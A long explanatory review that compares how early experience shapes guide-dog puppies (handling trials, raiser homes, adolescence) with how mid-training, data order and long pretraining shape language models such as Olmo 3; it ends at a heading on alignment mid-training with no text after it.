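The trial was small, with puppies from only six litters. Fox and Stelzner cite evidence that early handling affects animals of different genetic backgrounds differently, so a programme that helps these retriever families may help others less. The control puppies also lived with their treated littermates. If nervous puppies become braver around bolder ones, the trial would understate the benefit.

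On the other hand, bias could have exaggerated the effect. The study's investigators assessed the puppies at six weeks, when each treated puppy had already spent about 30 sessions with people from the trial. If any of those people also tested it, the puppy may have been responding to someone it knew. The eight-month questionnaire is less prone to this bias, but it records a raiser's opinion.

A trial with qualification as its outcome would be practical. By the cross-fostering calculation, detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 61% takes about 175 independent dogs. A split-litter design needs 0.7 times as many, or about 120 puppies, which The Seeing Eye breeds in three months. Detecting a difference between 75% and 65% with the same design would take about 455 puppies, fewer than it breeds in a year. Nobody would have to move a puppy to another mother, and volunteers would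 spend only minutes a day on each puppy.

Dogs are rarely followed long-term, mainly because they change owners. Gaillard, Chastant and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental risk factors in puppies and kittens for developing chronic disorders*, explain that one person usually breeds a puppy and another buys it, and nothing connects their records. Guide-dog schools are an exception because one organisation breeds the dog, supervises its upbringing and decides whether it qualifies.

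### Can a poor start be repaired?

The conclusion that dogs cannot form normal relationships with people after 14 weeks of isolation depends heavily on five puppies. Four of them had two weeks of contact. The fifth, a control puppy in Freedman's experiment, was petted every day for three months after the experiment ended and improved only slightly in the handling test. *Why you need to socialize your puppy* points out that stroking a frightened dog against its will may make the fear worse. A trainer today would instead begin at a distance the dog can tolerate and pair each small step closer with food. Nobody is likely to repeat the experiment with better methods, because raising puppies in isolation is now considered unethical.

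The quarantined puppies at Guiding Eyes were a milder case, with more hopeful results. Half of them were never placed with a raiser. Of the 15 that were, at about 15 weeks of age, 60% succeeded, compared with 54% of ordinary kennel puppies. Fifteen dogs are too few to show that they did as well (a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 84% would fit), and staff may have placed only the ones that had coped best. But some dogs clearly can spend two months in a bare pen during the socialization period and still become guides or breeders. Unlike Freedman's controls, these puppies had met people before the quarantine.

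Later training may repair some kinds of behaviour better than others. In a 2012 comparison that McEvoy and colleagues describe, dogs that had attended classes as adults obeyed commands as well as dogs that had attended as puppies, but the puppy-class dogs reacted better to strangers. This suggests that dogs can learn commands at any age and learn to be relaxed around strangers more easily when young. The evidence is weak because owners chose the classes themselves.

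The USDA, the American agriculture department, warns that even dogs well socialized at three months become fearful if the socialization does not continue. *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear* also found more fear and aggression in dogs that had suffered adversity at any point in their first six months than in dogs that had suffered it at other ages. A guide-dog puppy spends most of those six months away from the breeding station, in a home that the school chose but does not run.

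## Does the puppy raiser's home affect success in training?

Dogs from some volunteer homes qualify more often than dogs from others, but it is unclear whether the homes cause the difference. Serpell and Duffy came closest to an answer by comparing the homes of 978 young dogs owned by The Seeing Eye with the dogs' results in training. Puppies that a person had frightened, or that grew up without other animals, succeeded less often.

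### What the raisers reported

When each dog was 12 months old, its raiser rated it on the C-BARQ, the questionnaire about problem behaviour. Shortly before returning the dog at about 14 months, the raiser filled in a report on the household, the family's experience of raising puppies, and what the dog had encountered. The school then told the researchers how each dog had fared in training.

Serpell and Duffy first ran simple tests to find which features of a home were associated with a dog's behaviour or outcome. They then put those features together into a statistical model and removed the ones that added little. The table shows the features that remained in the model for training outcome.

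| Feature of the home | Estimated success rate | Odds ratio for success (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No person had frightened the puppy | 57% | 1 (reference) | |
| A person had frightened the puppy | 37% | 0.446 (0.245–0.812) | 0.008 |
| No other pets | 38% | 1 (reference) | |
| Other dogs | 49% | 1.525 (1.005–2.315) | 0.047 |
| Other pets but no dogs | 54% | 1.884 (1.144–3.103) | 0.013 |
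| Each guide-dog puppy the family had raised before | not given | 1.032 (0.999–1.065) | 0.054 |

The odds ratio for frights follows from the two success rates. The model predicts that 57 of every 100 puppies with no fright will succeed and 43 will fail, compared with 37 successes and 63 failures per 100 frightened puppies.

odds without a fright = 57 / 43 = 1.326

odds after a fright = 37 / 63 = 0.587

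odds ratio = 0.587 / 1.326 = 0.443

A frightened puppy is about 65% as likely to succeed as another (37% against 57%). The published odds ratio of 0.446 is lower because it compares odds rather than probabilities, so it doesn't mean that a fright more than halves a puppy's chances. Calculating the odds ratio from the table gives about 0.443 because the percentages there are rounded.

The success rates for all three kinds of household are probably too low, since even the highest, 54%, is below the 57% for dogs that had no fright. Statistical software often calculates such estimates as if every group were the same size. That seems to have happened here, because the two fright figures and the three pet figures both average 47%. The estimates would then treat half the puppies as having had a fright, when far fewer did. This does not affect the odds ratios.

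The width of the confidence interval can be used to estimate roughly how many dogs were frightened. With about 900 other dogs for comparison, an interval from 0.245 to 0.812 implies only about 50. If all those frights did harm, and together lowered the success rate of the frightened dogs by 20 points, preventing them would have produced about ten more successful dogs among the 978. Frights therefore can't explain most releases, though they may matter a good deal to an individual puppy.

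### Did the fright come before the fear?

Puppies that a person had frightened were also more afraid of strangers at 12 months. The model estimated that 29% of them showed at least some fear, compared with 8% of other puppies (odds ratio 4.60). Serpell and Duffy could not tell whether the experience made these dogs fearful or whether dogs that were already fearful were easier to frighten.

A raiser who sees a dog shrink from a stranger may well record it as a fright, so the question about frights and the C-BARQ questions about strangers partly measure the same thing. Raisers also filled in the report after they knew how the dog had turned out, and a raiser with a nervous dog has more reason to search their memory for a cause.

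Other results in the same study suggest that the fear often came first. The researchers compared C-BARQ scores for 741 dogs at 6 and 12 months, and the odds of a dog showing fear of strangers were the same at both ages (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.34). Serpell and Duffy suggest that such fears may develop earlier in life. Aggression towards strangers rose between 6 and 12 months in German Shepherds but hardly changed in the other breeds.

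These problems affect the link with training outcome less, because the school decides which dogs qualify. But the instructor reads the raiser's final report, and a mention of a fright could make the instructor watch that dog more closely. A dog that was fearful from the start would also be likely to fail whether or not anyone had frightened it.

The school could separate these possibilities by asking raisers to record frights when they happen. The case for a causal effect would be much stronger if, among dogs with the same C-BARQ scores at six months, those that had a fright after that age did worse in training.

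Serpell and Duffy required a p-value below about 0.006 in their behaviour models, because running several tests makes a false positive more likely. The results for frights (0.008) and for pets overall (0.040) don't meet that threshold. Both come from a single outcome model, so the threshold need not apply to them, but their p-values also don't account for all the household features that the researchers screened beforehand. The result for frights is reasonably solid, while the result for pets is provisional.

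Being frightened by another dog was not linked to training outcome in the final model. But puppies that an unfamiliar dog had attacked or threatened were more often afraid of other dogs at 12 months (51% against 40%) and more often aggressive towards strangers (42% against 31%).

### Experienced raisers

Dogs raised by more experienced families tended to behave better on most of the scales. The table gives the estimated share of dogs that showed any sign of each problem at 12 months, grouped by how many guide-dog puppies the family had raised before.

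| Behaviour | None before | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression towards the household | 41% | 25% | 30% | 16% |
| Aggression towards strangers | 41% | 39% | 40% | 26% |
| Aggression towards unfamiliar dogs | 46% | 34% | 39% | 32% |
| Fear of unfamiliar dogs | 54% | 45% | 39% | 45% |
| Fear of noises, traffic and objects | 82% | 74% | 73% | 72% |
| Sensitivity to touch, such as nail-clipping | 73% | 58% | 56% | 52% |

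Only the results for aggression towards the household and sensitivity to touch met the stricter threshold overall. In both, the largest difference is between families raising their first puppy and those that have raised one or two. If experience causes the improvement, a school would gain most by helping first-time raisers.

Serpell and Duffy think that raisers learn to prevent problems and get better at recognising when a dog is afraid. But experienced raisers may simply judge dogs differently. Any score above zero counted as "present" rather than "absent", so one mild rating from an anxious beginner was enough to change a dog's category. People who are good with dogs may also be the ones who volunteer again, in which case experience would be a sign of skill that training could not easily give a newcomer.

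Raisers' experience had a weaker link to the training outcome, which does not depend on how raisers score their dogs. Each previous puppy multiplied the odds of success by 1.032, which just missed statistical significance. If a beginner's puppy had a 50% chance of success, ten previous puppies would multiply the odds by 1.37 and raise the chance to about 58%. For a family that had raised 200 puppies, as one Seeing Eye family has, the same calculation gives an implausible chance of over 99%. The odds evidently do not rise by the same factor with every puppy, and a few families with very long records may have distorted the estimate.

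Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2016), in *Social rearing environment influences dog behavioral development*, studied another population, the puppies of the British charity Guide Dogs. Volunteers rated their dogs at 5, 8 and 12 months by marking a 100 mm line for each question, and 224 of the volunteers also answered 11 questions about the home. Dogs whose carers had raised more guide-dog puppies were slightly less energetic and distractible, by about 0.6% for each previous puppy. Having owned pet dogs made no difference, so the skills or traits that mattered seem specific to people who raise guide dogs.

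The British effects were small, with the home explaining between 2.3% and 8.5% of the variation in the dogs' scores, depending on the behaviour. Part of the remaining variation must be error in the ratings, since the researchers accepted a scale as reliable if agreement between two members of a household exceeded 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Harvey's team did not find out which dogs qualified. However, the 2021 review by Bray and colleagues lists high energy and distractibility among the traits associated with release, so even a small reduction in them could be useful.

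The way schools place puppies could distort all of these comparisons. If a school sends its more difficult puppies to experienced families, the benefit of experience will look smaller than it is, while if experienced families choose first and pick calm puppies, it will look larger. Schools could remove this problem by assigning puppies to suitable homes at random, without otherwise changing how they raise them.

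### Other animals and children

The results for other animals are harder to explain than those for experience. At The Seeing Eye, about 15% of dogs raised with other dogs showed aggression towards the household, compared with 34% of dogs with no animal company. (The paper prints 1.5%, but its odds ratio of 0.35 implies 15%.) Dogs raised with other kinds of pets showed this aggression about as often as dogs with no animal company, at 35%, yet they had the highest success rate. Lower aggression towards the household therefore can't explain their success. Perhaps people who keep several animals handle them better, or a puppy that grows up with a cat is easier to lead past one.

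Studies elsewhere do not show a consistent benefit from other dogs:

- In the British study, dogs that lived with another dog scored 5.7% higher for energy, which is a disadvantage for a guide. Dogs that played with others more often had slightly fewer problems when separated from their carers.
- In Australia, Batt, Batt and colleagues (2009), in *The Value of Puppy Raisers' Assessments of Potential Guide Dogs' Behavioral Tendencies*, found that the number of dogs in the household was one of the two most important predictors of success at Guide Dogs NSW/ACT. The other was the raiser's own prediction.
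- A separate Australian study of German Shepherds, which Serpell and Duffy cite, found that dogs raised with another dog did worse on tests of fearfulness.

In Britain, each child in the home was associated with an excitability score about 6.2% higher. Dogs that met children more often were also rated as slightly more trainable, but Harvey and colleagues point out that people may let an obedient dog meet children more often. At The Seeing Eye, dogs in homes with teenagers were somewhat more likely to be aggressive towards other dogs and sensitive to touch, though neither result met the stricter threshold.

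The Swedish study *Foster Owner Factors Influence Temperament Test Results of Military Dogs* (Jones, 2013) used forms that volunteers had filled in when they applied to foster a German Shepherd for the armed forces. Unlike in the other studies, a dog's later behaviour could not have influenced the answers. Dogs from homes with children or with small pets such as rabbits entered service less often, and dogs from flats entered service more often than dogs from houses or farms. Having another dog at home gave no clear advantage.

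Jones suspects this pattern arises because people with a farm, horses or several children have less time for a young dog. The army offered each volunteer three group training sessions, and dogs with more recorded training were more likely to enter service: 23% did so at the lowest of three training levels, 33% at the middle and 47% at the highest. But keen volunteers attend more sessions and probably do more at home as well, and a volunteer whose dog is difficult may stop coming, so the sessions may explain little of the difference.

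### Time left alone

Swedish dogs that spent more time alone at home were more likely to pass the army's selection test, according to a 2014 study by Foyer and her colleagues, whose abstract appears in Faunalytics' *Dogs First Years Predict The Outcome Of Future Behaviors*. The foster families of 71 dogs filled in an adapted C-BARQ, a questionnaire about dog behavior, and the dogs were tested at about 17 months. The successful dogs had been alone for an average of 2.97 hours a day and the unsuccessful ones for 2.04 hours (p = 0.050).

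If the margins printed with those averages are standard errors, as the p-value suggests, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to nearly two hours a day. The researchers also tested many other factors, so this difference may be due to chance. And families are more willing to leave a dog that copes well, so a calm temperament could explain both the hours alone and the success.

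The Swedish application forms rule out that last explanation, because volunteers had to state in advance whether the puppy would be alone for more than four hours a day. Dogs whose families answered yes entered service more often, but only 14 applicants gave that answer. The published test statistic implies that about seven of those 14 dogs entered service, compared with just under a quarter of the others. If one fewer had done so, the result would not have been significant. The answers also record only what families planned, and Jones notes that it would be better to ask about hours alone during the fostering.

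The British data suggest something similar. Dogs left alone for one to two hours at the weekend were less distractible and had fewer separation problems than dogs left for under an hour, but neither link remained when the researchers analysed the features of the home together. All three results fit the idea that a young dog benefits from learning to be alone for a while, but none is strong enough to support it on its own.

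The Swedish results may not apply to guide dogs. In Foyer's study, dogs that passed the test were also more restless and more likely to chase shadows or spots of light, whereas guide-dog schools tend to release dogs for hyperactivity and chasing.

### Adolescence

Many raisers find that a puppy which used to obey them stops doing so at about eight months. Asher, England and colleagues (2020) tested this with Guide Dogs puppies in *Teenage dogs?*. They recorded how often each dog failed to obey "sit", a command it already knew well, when its carer gave it and when a stranger did. They tested 82 dogs at five months and 80 at eight months, including 69 at both ages.

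The odds that a dog repeatedly ignored its carer's command were 2.14 times as high at eight months as at five, while the odds of ignoring a stranger's command fell to 0.40 of their earlier level. The evidence for both changes is weaker than it looks. The paper gives a 95% interval of 1.46 to 3.11 for the carer, but its p-value of 0.044 implies roughly 1.0 to 4.5, so the printed interval seems to cover only one standard error on either side.

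A larger set of ratings supports the finding. Carers of 285 dogs rated them less trainable at eight months than at five, then more trainable at 12 months. The training supervisors, who knew the dogs less well, rated the same dogs more trainable at eight months than at five. The dogs evidently remembered their training and were less responsive only to their carers.

Dogs also showed 36% more separation-related behaviour, such as agitation when the carer left, at eight months than at five or 12. At eight months only, carers rated the dogs with more of this behaviour as less obedient. Asher and colleagues compare this with human teenagers, who argue more with their parents if they feel insecure in the relationship. A simpler explanation is that the same carer supplied both scores, and a carer having a hard month with a dog rates it worse on everything. That would not explain the results of the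 "sit" test, which carers did not score.

The team inferred puberty from age and breed in most of the dogs. In 70 females they recorded the first season, which came earlier in dogs that had sought more attention from their carers at five months.

The dip does not show that adolescence is a sensitive period, because the team did not give dogs the same experience at different ages. Asher and colleagues describe such a period only as a possibility worth investigating. Chastant provides some biological support, reporting that a dog's brain continues to mature until at least 36 weeks, or about eight months. Serpell and Duffy also could not say whether a fright does more damage at one age than another.

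Ordinary pets may take longer to settle. In the British cohort described in *Owner-Perceived Undesirable Behaviours in Young Dogs and Changes with Age* (2025), owners reported barking, pulling on the lead and failing to come when called most often when the dogs were 12 months old, and less often after that. The guide-dog puppies had recovered by that age. Their carers had the charity's training and supervisors, but the two studies asked about different behaviours, so the comparison is rough.

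The dip matters to a school that uses raisers' ratings to predict which dogs will qualify. *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire* (2021) examines how well ratings at eight months predict the outcome. That is the age at which carers see the dogs at their worst. The ratings can still be useful for ranking dogs of the same age, but a school that judged eight-month-olds against a fixed standard might give up on a dog that would have recovered by its first birthday.

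### Help for the raisers

Schools rely on volunteer puppy raisers because a puppy raised in kennels would not get the house-training and socialization it needs, according to *Facilitators and Barriers to Assistance Dog Puppy Raisers' Engagement* (2021). *Exploring the Experiences of Volunteer Assistance Dog Puppy Raisers* (2023), a study at two Australian university campuses, describes their work as long and demanding.

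*Application of an Adapted Behaviour Change Wheel to Assistance Dog Puppy Raising* (Mai, Howell and colleagues, 2023) combines three studies of what helps volunteer puppy raisers. One used interviews with 17 experienced raisers and staff, and another was an online survey of 231 raisers in seven countries, mostly the United States. The third followed eight raisers at an Australian university, interviewing them monthly from before the puppy arrived until the end of the programme.

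In the survey, raisers who rated their own training and socialisation of the puppy highly also rated the puppy as more trainable and adaptable, and less anxious, excitable and distractible. The puppy's breed and sex made no significant difference. Mai's team conclude that raisers' practices may be among the best predictors of a puppy's behaviour. But each raiser rated both the practices and the puppy, on statements such as "I put enough time into my puppy's socialisation." Someone who is pleased with a puppy will probably be pleased with how they raised it, so the link would appear even if their efforts had little effect.

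Raisers who had a mentor, meaning a more experienced raiser from the same programme, reported better training and socialization. Those who could call on a puppy sitter for a few hours or a weekend reported less excitable puppies. The eight Australian raisers valued emotional support from friends, relatives and colleagues, and this support might keep volunteers from giving up. If experience does produce better dogs, keeping volunteers would matter as much as recruiting them.

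A puppy's behavior can also affect how it is raised. In the interviews, some raisers were reluctant to take an energetic, distractible puppy out in public, so it had fewer chances to get used to busy places. A survey of that home would show little socialization and a badly behaved puppy, and a reader might blame the raiser. Mai and colleagues call the influence "bidirectional" and say their evidence cannot show cause and effect.

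Their proposed support programme is based on the idea that people change their behaviour only when they have the ability, opportunity and motivation to do so. To take a puppy to a shopping centre, for example, a raiser needs to know how to handle it there, have the time and transport, and want to go. A school that only sends out instructions addresses only ability. It could also provide a sitter or ask a raiser's employer to allow the puppy at work.

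None of the three studies measured whether the dogs qualified. A school could test whether mentors help by assigning them to a randomly chosen half of its first-time raisers and comparing how many dogs in each group qualify. If The Seeing Eye places a third of its 500 puppies a year with beginners, it could enroll about 170 a year. Detecting a rise in success from 65% to 75% takes about 650 dogs, so enrolling them would take nearly four years.

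## What lies between pretraining and fine-tuning in AI training?

Mid-training, the short stage that follows pretraining, more than doubled one open model's math score. Its effects are easier to study than those of a puppy's upbringing, because a developer can copy a model, give each copy different mid-training and compare the results. Many developers publish only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built them.

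### Mid-training in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for the smaller model and 5.5 trillion for the larger one. Mid-training added 100 billion, less than 2% as many. For the larger model, pretraining lasted about 45 days and mid-training a day and a half.

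The 100 billion tokens come from a collection called the Dolmino mix, which has 24 sources. The table adds them up by type.

| Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32.4 | The best-rated 10% of the pretraining web pages |
| Code | 20.0 | Python programs that another model tidied up |
| Mathematics | 19.2 | Maths web pages that another model rewrote |
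| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Reddit threads turned into multiple-choice questions |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3 | Step-by-step solutions from other models |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 | Examples that developers normally use in fine-tuning |

Training on a narrow range of text changes the same parameters that a model uses for everything else, so the model can lose abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. The web pages and papers in the top row are included to limit forgetting. About 27 billion tokens in that row came from the pretraining data, after the team filtered it for quality.

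To choose the other sources, the team ran small trials. In a typical trial, they trained one copy of the model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion from the web, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They then used promising sources in a full 100-billion-token trial, followed by a quick round of fine-tuning to check that the gains remained.

Gains in one area often came with losses in another. When the team replaced the question-and-answer and instruction data with more maths, code and reasoning data, the maths score rose from 57.3 to 60.8, but the score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. Leaving out the maths, code and reasoning data lowered the maths score to 27.5 and improved almost nothing else.

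The reasoning and instruction data prepare the model for post-training. Including them raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 even before post-training, with the total number of tokens held constant. The team removed the markers that chat software uses to separate a user's messages from the model's. Models trained on these markers kept printing them in their answers, and their score on a school maths test dropped from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers.

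After mid-training, the team trained the models to handle longer documents, raising the limit from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. This took 50 billion tokens of training for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About two-thirds of the text again came from the Dolmino mix, to protect performance on short texts. The table shows the scores at each point. The larger model's middle score comes from averaging the parameters of two separate mid-training runs, which worked better than either run alone.

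| Test group | 7B: pretraining | 7B: mid-training | 7B: long documents | 32B: pretraining | 32B: mid-training | 32B: long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
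| Open-ended questions | 68.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

Post-training therefore starts from a model that is much better at maths and code, and somewhat better at everything else, than the one pretraining produced. Some of the maths gain probably comes from practice on similar questions. The team generated 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in a well-known maths benchmark, though they removed text that matched test questions.

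The table also compares each model with its earlier version, so it cannot separate the effect of the chosen data from that of longer training. The small trials can separate the two because they had a web-only control. In one of them, reasoning data raised the score on school maths from 18.4 to 26.8 and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 55.2 to 53.7.

### Where the stage begins and ends

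Authors disagree about what belongs to mid-training. Ettinger's team treats the work on long documents as a separate stage, but *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) include it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "continued pretraining" as another name for mid-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use "continued pretraining" only when developers switch entirely to specialised text, and require mid-training to keep some general text.

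Developers also order the steps differently. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Meta extended Llama 3.1 to long documents before mid-training, while Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 were extended after mid-training and GLM 4.5 only after supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training makes up 2% to 20% of training in the models that Liu and colleagues list. Results about "mid-training" in different papers may therefore concern quite different procedures.

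### Comparison with going straight to fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues tested the value of the stage by training small models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, from scratch on 128 billion tokens each. The control models trained on ordinary web text throughout. The others switched partway to a mix of web text and 5% to 20% other data, such as code, maths or instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on four small datasets.

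The table gives the loss on each fine-tuning task for the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over five runs. Loss here is how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning task | Web text only | With 20% code | With 12% maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.174 | 1.888 | 2.175 |
| School maths | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.851 |
| General instructions | 3.316 | 3.315 | 3.310 |
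| Science questions | 1.858 | 1.873 | 1.876 |

A loss of *L* means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−*L*). For Python, this probability rose from about 11% (e^−2.174) to about 15% (e^−1.888). Code data helped with the code task and maths data with the maths task, but each had little effect on the other two tasks. Mixes of instructions, general knowledge or better web pages made almost no difference to any task in these models.

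The researchers also measured forgetting, using the loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning. Maths mid-training reduced this loss from 3.134 to 3.018 in the models fine-tuned on maths. Code mid-training left it almost unchanged in the models fine-tuned on code (3.075 against 3.070), so the gain in coding did not reduce general ability.

The comparison between mixes is not entirely fair because the researchers started each mix at a different point to avoid repeating text. The code mix began after about 13 billion tokens, so those models trained on about 23 billion tokens of code in total. The instruction mix began after about 84 billion tokens and contained only 5% instructions, or about 2 billion tokens. Instructions may have made little difference because there were so few of them.

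The code phase also lasted for nine-tenths of the training, although Liu and colleagues define mid-training as shorter than the pretraining before it. For code, the experiment is evidence for adding specialised text early and continuing to train on it. It is weaker evidence about a brief stage at the end like Olmo 3's.

### Why a bridge might help

Liu and colleagues propose that mid-training bridges the general text of pretraining and the narrow data of fine-tuning. In their smallest models, the gain from mid-training tended to be larger when the mid-training mix matched the token frequencies of the fine-tuning data more closely than ordinary web text did (a correlation of 0.87).

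They also give a mathematical argument about forgetting. Each fine-tuning step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on the new task. If that direction also reduces the loss on the old text, the model forgets little. Adding up all the steps gives a ceiling:

forgetting ≤ −η × *A* + η × *S* × (starting loss on the new task − lowest possible loss)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. *A* is the total agreement between the directions that would improve the model on the new task and on the old text, and *S* is the limit on how sharply the loss on the old text can curve. A model that has already trained on similar material starts fine-tuning with a lower loss on the new task, so the last term is smaller. But a lower ceiling does not guarantee less forgetting, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that their assumptions hold for large language models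 in general.

Mixing in general text also seems to matter. In models with 160 million parameters, Python loss after fine-tuning was 2.134 with a 20% code mix, 2.219 after a complete switch to code, and 2.314 with no code. The complete switch also caused the most forgetting. The switched models had trained on about twice as much code as the mixed models, but they started on it only after 83 billion tokens, which could explain part of their disadvantage.

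When the researchers varied the timing directly, starting with 10% code after 42 billion tokens gave better results than 20% after 63 billion or 30% after 84 billion, even though the later schedules contained more code in total (about 13 billion tokens against 9 billion). Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were less adaptable by the later starting points.

A simpler explanation is that the learning rate fell throughout training, to about a tenth of its peak by 105 billion tokens, so late text had less effect on the parameters. That would explain why late code helped less, but not why an 80% code mix did worse than a 10% mix when both began at 105 billion tokens.

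Mid-training can also affect reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens the successful ones. Across six model families, *PRISM* (2026) reports that mid-training raised the average score on six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and that reinforcement learning afterwards added another 8 to 12. Reinforcement learning without mid-training achieved much less. In a controlled experiment with a fixed computing budget, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that using both stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training.

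*Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens and combines skills a model already has, and that mid-training can supply those it lacks.

### Does the order of the data matter?

Curriculum learning means choosing the order of a model's training data. Jeffrey Elman argued in 1993 that networks benefit from starting small, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed the idea in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They compared it to a school syllabus, with easy or uniform examples first and harder or more varied ones later. Liu and colleagues point out that the term now covers any deliberate ordering, so mid-training is a curriculum with a few very large steps.

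A fair test of whether data order matters requires training models on the same data in different orders. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports such a test, done after training models on text arranged by estimated difficulty. The researchers picked three runs in which performance had peaked early, shuffled the text used up to the peak and trained on it again. The shuffled text gave better results than random text from the whole collection, so part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest material. But the ordered text did better still. The test somewhat favours ordering, because the researchers chose the runs and stopping points at which it had looked best.

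The effect of data order may shrink as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. Random order made training less stable in small models, but the gaps narrowed in larger ones. These results describe the training process, not the performance of the finished models. Sorting by difficulty also changed which sources appeared at each point in training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

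Larger gains appear when data is scarce. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025), researchers ordered texts by their estimated influence on the model. The best of several versions beat random order by 12.4 percentage points with one type of model and 4.6 with another. Earlier curricula often imitated childhood, moving from speech addressed to children to complex text. The successful orders did not follow that pattern, and the researchers suspect they worked because of how networks train, not because they resembled human development.

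The order of individual texts matters most in small models or with little data. There is better evidence that the timing of large blocks of specialised text matters, but that evidence also comes from small models.

### Do networks have sensitive periods?

Freedman's team gave puppies the same experience at different ages. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, did the same with networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. They blurred the photographs, as a cataract would, at the start of training and later switched to sharp ones. Every network then trained for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data.

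If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate could be three times as high as normal. In another version, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was improving quickly, and little or none when it began much later. The curve of harm against starting time resembled one for kittens that had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

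Turning the pictures upside down had no lasting effect once the researchers turned them back. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that fine detail does not exist.

The effect also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so a falling learning rate cannot be the whole cause. Achille's team found another possible cause, a change in how strongly the network's output depended on its parameters. This dependence rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the harm done by blurring at each point followed nearly the same curve. The team concluded that early training settles which connections matter and that later training does little to rearrange them.

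These experiments measured lasting damage from bad data in image-classification networks. They did not test whether especially good data has a larger effect early in training, which a developer choosing a curriculum would want to know.

### When long pretraining makes a model harder to change

Language models can become harder to fine-tune if pretraining goes on for too long. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to versions of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the version with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a reasoning test. It scored about the same as a version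 with only 1.5 trillion.

Springer's team attributes this to growing fragility. They trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each one's parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it damages a long-trained model more. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill but increased the loss of old ones. "Harder to fine-tune" can therefore mean that a model loses more of its old skills, even if it learns the new task well.

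Models can also learn more slowly as training continues. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. This resembles a test for a sensitive period because the models received the same data at different stages of training.

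At first, more training generally helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese. Later it hurt. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models but only after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. The three smallest models that the researchers tested on a constant mixture of the eight languages also declined eventually, so the abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. The researchers fitted a formula to the starting points:

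*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

*P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to slow. For 1 billion parameters, *T* is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which is not far from the amount of pretraining at which OLMo-1B began to do worse after fine-tuning. For 7 billion parameters, *T* corresponds to about 9 trillion tokens, which fits Springer's finding that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens did not have this problem.

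By the same formula, the larger Olmo 3 model would start to slow at about 32 trillion tokens, nearly six times its pretraining. On this estimate, both Olmo 3 models can still learn new material well when mid-training begins. The estimate is rough because the larger model has about 100 times as many parameters as any model Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested.

Developers may be able to delay the decline with weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay in pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. Some models that were worse than others after pretraining were better after fine-tuning. In Achille's image networks, stronger weight decay also made the critical period longer and less sharp.

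## Does alignment mid-training change what later training teaches?

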